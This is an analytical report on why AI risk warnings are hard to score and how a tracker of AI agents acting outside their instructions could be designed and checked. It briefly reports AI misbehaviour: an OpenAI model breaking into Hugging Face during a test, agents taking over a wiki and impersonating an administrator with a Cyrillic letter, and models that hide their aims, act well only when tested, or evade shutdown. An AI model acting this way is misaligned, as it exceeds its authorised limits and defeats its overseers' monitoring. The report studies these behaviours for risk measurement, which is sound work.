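The cases in this section can't show how often AI alarms are wrong, even though about half of these were. They were included because they were already well known, and the warnings people know about tend to be those that caused an argument. Suppose developers had published 200 ratings, of which ten were wrong, and that six of the wrong ones and two of the correct ones became famous. The famous ones alone would suggest an error rate of 75%, when the true rate was 5%. Estimating the real rate would require every rating developers have issued, including the many routine findings that a model was below a threshold, and a later check on each.

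These cases also leave out errors that never became public. A false alarm becomes known only if the developer announced it, while a rating that was too low becomes known only if someone retests the model or the model causes an incident. OpenAI appears in most of these cases partly because it publicised its decisions, which is no reason to think its judgement is worse than that of companies that disclose less.

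| Warning or rating | Later verdict | Could action explain the outcome? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI, November 2019: no strong evidence of misuse | only until the full release | too high for this model, early for the technology |
| Schmidt, June 2023, and the World Economic Forum, January 2024, on elections | Alan Turing Institute, November 2024, and Kapoor and Narayanan, December 2024: little measurable effect | partly | too high for AI fakes, though loosely worded |
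| AISI on the pace of cyber progress, November 2025 | AISI, February to December 2026: faster than projected | no | too low |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability, September 2026 | AISI, December 2026: supports "critical" | no, safeguards were off | probably right about ability |
| Five Eyes on cyberattacks, June 2026 | NCSC, November 2026: marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | may have limited the rise | probably right, but early to judge |
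| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and biology, May 2025 | none that settles it | yes | cannot be scored yet |
| OpenAI on GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | none | yes, OpenAI withheld the model | cannot be scored yet |

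## How to build a tracker that can be checked

Nobody can state an error rate for AI alarms, because there is no complete list of past readings that shows whether each was later judged correct. A new tracker could start such a list on its first day if its publishers made most of the design choices before the first reading. The example below is an invented tracker of AI agents that act outside their instructions.

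### What the tracker forecasts

The publishers have to decide what counts as one case and how long they will wait for its outcome. Here a case is the public release of a new model, and the time limit is 12 months. The publishers need a fixed definition of a case so that they can count cases. If there were no time limit, nobody could ever call an alarm false, because the harm might still come.

Counting releases leaves out models that do harm before release, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face during a test. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 94% thought developers should assess risk before training a model. Counting training runs would be more complete, but outsiders rarely know when one starts. A public tracker is better off counting releases and listing harm from unreleased models separately, as a gap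 in its coverage.

News of an outcome can also arrive late. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before telling the public. The judges should therefore wait, say, six months after the horizon ends before labeling a case, and reopen the label if new evidence appears.

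The next step is to define a ladder of outcomes from minor harm to catastrophe. A tracker that forecasts only catastrophe has nothing to score, and publishers who write the definitions after seeing the readings can choose ones that make the tracker look accurate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks six risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Each risk needs its own ladder because the steps differ. The invented tracker's ladder has five rungs, and the probability for each rung is the chance of that outcome or anything worse.

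| Rung | Outcome within 12 months of release | Average stated probability | Expected cases in 40 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the model exceeds its authorised limits | 30% | 12 |
| 2 | it damages an outside organisation's systems or data | 10% | 4 |
| 3 | it causes a death or $10 million in losses | 2% | 0.8 |
| 4 | it causes 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| 5 | it causes a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 0.01% | 0.004 |

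No list written in advance will include every way that AI could do harm. On the wiki, for example, the agents impersonated an administrator by replacing one letter of the name with a near-identical Cyrillic one. Rungs 2 to 5 avoid most of this problem because they describe the damage rather than the method. But they fit slow harms badly. Gradual loss of control, which Chin treats as a separate risk from sudden loss of control, would need a second ladder, with rungs based on measures such as the share of a country's official decisions that no person can overrule.

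Stating a probability for every rung lets outsiders check calibration and users weigh the danger against the downsides of acting. It also shows which forecasts people can test. Forty releases should produce about a dozen cases on rung 1 or above, but a catastrophe would be expected only once in 10,000 releases.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a probability alone tells readers too little. Analysts should also state the strength of the evidence for the outcome and of the evidence against it. The publishers can easily do both. Readers who see a forecast of 0.01% marked "weak evidence either way" will know that the figure is close to a guess. If the forecasts come from a panel, the publishers should also fix in advance the formula for combining them. They could reward forecasts for the top rungs by reciprocal scoring, as *Improving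 Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends.

### Choosing parts that would change minds

The publishers also need indicators to base these probabilities on. They could choose these by asking which near-term findings would most change informed people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were 22 forecasters and experts: 11 concerned ones, who put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and 11 sceptics, who put it at 0.12%. Over eight weeks, the participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. All the participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, they gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated the chance of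 catastrophe if the answer was no.

They scored each question by how much its answer should reduce a person's uncertainty. Let p be the person's probability of catastrophe, q the chance of a yes, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and a no. The expected reduction is

H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)], where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

H measures uncertainty, and is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. Suppose a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that a question resolves yes at 35%. A yes would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of their uncertainty on average, which is small but about as much as the concerned group's best questions removed.

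The table gives group medians for some of the most informative questions and for one frightening but unlikely event. The concerned group began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they don't always average out to the starting figure.

| What happens by 2030 | Chance of a yes (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned: risk after yes / no | Sceptics: risk after yes / no |
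|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
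| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That makes sense for the participants, but such questions work poorly in a tracker, because the tracker would follow expert opinion and might also influence it.

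The question about independent testers is more useful because it concerns what AI can do and matters to both groups. It was also the best question for reducing disagreement, though not by much. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The gap would grow to 30.3 points if the answer were yes and shrink to 19.2 if it were no. Their combined forecast gave a yes a 22% chance, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, roughly 5% smaller. Most of the expected narrowing would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried after a no. The answer may come well before 2030. In October 2026, the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* reported that Anthropic expected one of the three abilities before long.

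Six questions were uninformative to the median person in both groups. They included whether US economic growth would average 4% a year, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether the US government would require tests before deployment. A tracker built from such measures would not change either group's estimates.

No single question is likely to move the sceptics far. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. The two groups would agree only after many such findings.

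The method measures what would persuade people, which may differ from what would be dangerous. The answers were also unstable. In the hour-long forecasts, supposing that AI was killing growing numbers of people lowered the concerned group's median to 17%, but in a ten-minute version of the question it raised the median to 37%. Participants may have read the two versions differently, or, with more time to think, decided that deaths would force governments to act. Either way, a publisher should not turn these figures directly into weights for an index.

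Interviews may produce better questions than choosing by popularity. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimates of human extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated some of these and the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. One asked whether AI systems would take away basic rights on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It removed 3.6% of the raters' uncertainty, while the best of the popular questions removed 0.3%. Eight raters, all fairly sceptical about AI risk, are too few to settle the ranking, and the interviews took a lot of work.

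A sensible tracker would include questions that matter to each group and that a measurement or a documented event can settle, leaving out questions about opinion. If it used only one group's questions, the other group would have no reason to heed the results.

### A record that outsiders can score

Publishers should archive every reading with its date, the data behind it and the version of the method, and never overwrite these records. Otherwise nobody can later tell what users saw at the time. Such a record can start in public, as with Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Since August 2024, anyone has been able to use the public forecasting site to forecast human extinction from AI, alongside four of the most informative questions from the interviews.

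Full publication could help attackers if a reading is based on details of a dangerous ability. In that case, the publishers can withhold the file and release only its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents, on the day of the reading. When they publish the file years later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered it.

Independent judges who have not seen the readings should decide the outcomes, because self-interest and knowledge of a published figure can both bias a verdict. Outside judges can also draw distinctions that a single verdict of "safe" would hide. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However,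 the people with the best evidence are usually inside the company, and outside judges may have to accept limits on what they can publish. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for this work. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it then redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative.

METR's reviewers had also read the company's assessment, so they knew the reading. A tracker could use two panels, one with access to private evidence and one that sees only public evidence and no readings. If their verdicts often differed, readers would know that the public record was a poor basis for scoring.

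The publishers should print a simple rule's forecast next to each reading, to show whether the tracker adds anything beyond the rule. They could pick a rule that is easy to beat, so they should name two or three before the first reading and keep reporting them all.

### Alarms and what people do about them

The publishers should use the cost rule to set the alarm level and openly state the costs they used. If extra monitoring of a release costs $1 million and would avoid a $5 million loss, the invented tracker should raise an alarm when the probability of rung 2 or worse reaches 20%.

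People will dispute the costs, and a hospital has more to lose than a games studio, but stating the figures lets each user substitute their own. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% probability of its worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Under the cost rule, 5% is the right threshold if acting costs a twentieth of the loss. Someone who thinks acting costs a thousandth of the loss should want an alarm at 0.1%.

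After each alarm, the publishers should record who acted, when and how. Without this record, readers can't tell an alarm that prevented harm from a false one. Koessler and Schuett stress that companies need procedures to ensure that risk assessments affect decisions. They also review bow tie analysis, which uses a diagram with a risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and marks the controls that could block each path. The publishers could use such a diagram to record which controls a developer added after the alarm. Many developers will refuse to answer, and the publishers should then enter "unknown" instead of "no action".

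### Forty releases

Suppose developers release 40 models in the tracker's first year, and the tracker raises ten alarms. The judges later find that six of the 40 models reached rung 2 or higher, the level the publishers had defined as dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| No alarm | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 6 | 34 | 40 |

Precision is 5 out of 10, or 50%, and sensitivity is 5 out of 6, or 83%. A tracker that raised ten alarms at random would have about a 1 in 500 chance of catching at least five of the six, so this one almost certainly contains some information about danger.

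How much information the tracker provides is far less certain. The 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97% by Wilson's method, a common formula for small samples. A more cautious exact method gives 36% to almost 100%. The tracker might therefore miss more than half of dangerous models or hardly any. The next table shows how the Wilson interval would narrow if the tracker kept catching five in six.

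| Dangerous cases | Caught | Releases needed | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 40 | 44–97% |
| 12 | 10 | 80 | 55–95% |
| 24 | 20 | 160 | 64–93% |
| 54 | 45 | 360 | 71–91% |

Twelve dangerous cases would be enough to show that the tracker probably catches more than half of them. Measuring its sensitivity to within about ten percentage points would take 54 cases, or nine years at six a year. Counting rung 1 as dangerous would produce cases about twice as fast, but the result would describe milder events. These estimates assume that the cases are independent. If three of the six dangerous releases were versions of one model, a single good judgement would be counted three times.

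The other parts of the record affect how to interpret the score. Suppose one of the simple rules was to raise an alarm for the ten models that used the most computing power in training, and it caught four of the six. The tracker would then have caught only one more release than the rule, so there would be no good evidence that it adds anything to a list of the largest models. Suppose also that developers added safeguards after three of the five false alarms. If all three alarms had prevented harm, the true precision would be 80% and the sensitivity 89%.

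At the stated costs, the tracker is useful even with these doubts. Without monitoring, six losses would cost $30 million, while monitoring every release would cost $40 million. Monitoring only the ten releases with alarms would cost $10 million and, if monitoring works, leave one $5 million loss.

### Retiring parts that stop working

The publishers should score each period separately, because a good decade can hide later decline, as it did with the political instability model. Some parts of a tracker stop working for reasons that publishers can see without outcome data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many software developers now have AI agents work on several tasks at once. This complicates studies that measure AI's benefit by the time each task takes, and METR is changing its study design.

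Scores alone take a long time to show that an indicator should be retired. If an indicator gave a warning before five of six dangerous releases in one year and three of six in the next, a fall at least that large would happen about 27% of the time even if the indicator were just as reliable as before. Publishers who drop an indicator after every bad year will mostly be reacting to luck. They should write the retirement rule in advance and include conditions that can be checked without outcome data, such as every new model passing the test.

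An old indicator should run alongside its replacement for a while so that users can compare the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says that its comparison of periods was limited mainly by the shortage of tests that span a wide range of models. The old scores should also stay attached to the old version. Otherwise the publishers could make the tracker's record look better by deleting whatever had failed.

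### Do minor harms predict catastrophe?

Publishers can use the ladder to test forecasts of minor harm, but minor harm may have different causes from catastrophe. Suppose better training halves the number of clumsy errors by AI agents but does nothing about a rare model that deliberately hides its aims. Cases on rungs 1 and 2 would fall by about half while the probability of rung 5 stayed the same. Minor harm could even fall as the risk of catastrophe rises, since a more capable model might make fewer visible mistakes and be more dangerous.

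Chin's discussion of sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" partly supports the ladder. In complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can interact and cause a disaster. Small failures therefore matter, but counting them does little to predict which combination will cause one.

Publishers can reduce the problem by choosing minor outcomes on the same causal path as the catastrophe, as nuclear regulators do with precursors. They can also test the early links in that path by measuring, for example, what share of rung 1 cases go on to rung 2. They can't test the last links this way, so success on the lower rungs only weakly supports the forecasts at the top. Failure on the lower rungs is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a method's forecasts of a million deaths if it can't predict damage to a single company.

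### Developers may train to the measure

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If a tracker's alarm delays a release, the developer has a reason to lower the tracker's reading, whether or not the danger falls. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the tracker's published test scenarios and in 20% of new ones. After the developer trains it on scenarios similar to the published ones, the rate falls to 2% in the published scenarios but only to 15% in new ones, so the published test overstates the improvement.

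Training a model to a test of ability makes it look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success on benchmarks and inside AI companies. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Training to the test may not be the cause, because real work is messier than a benchmark and its results are harder to check. But a gap that large would badly distort any estimate of danger that treated benchmark results as a measure of real work.

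The best protection against a misleading public score is a hidden set of test scenarios that the publishers replace regularly. If a developer has fixed the underlying fault, the hidden score will improve along with the public one. If only the public score improves, the gap shows how much it overstates the progress. Hidden tests don't help against a model that recognises any test and behaves well until it is over. For that, the tracker needs data on outcomes from real use, which developers can also influence by reporting fewer incidents.

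### AI may change before the test ends

The last verdict on the 40 releases would arrive two and a half years after the first release. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in METR's original task-length chart at four months. At that pace, models would handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a 12-month horizon. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its update to keep up with the models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

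A verdict on a 2026 model is of little use in 2029, so part of the answer is to test the method across generations of models. If the same rules have identified the dangerous releases in three successive generations, there is some reason to trust them on the fourth. The publishers can also shorten the horizon to three months for the lowest rungs and give every reading an expiry date, after which it becomes "unknown".

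These measures don't remove the objection. If it takes nine years to measure a tracker's sensitivity precisely, most of its parts will have been replaced by then, so users may never have a precise figure for the version they are using. They can find out much sooner that a tracker is bad. If it had caught only one of the six dangerous releases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 3% to 56%, so one year's releases would be enough to show that it probably misses about half or more of dangerous models.
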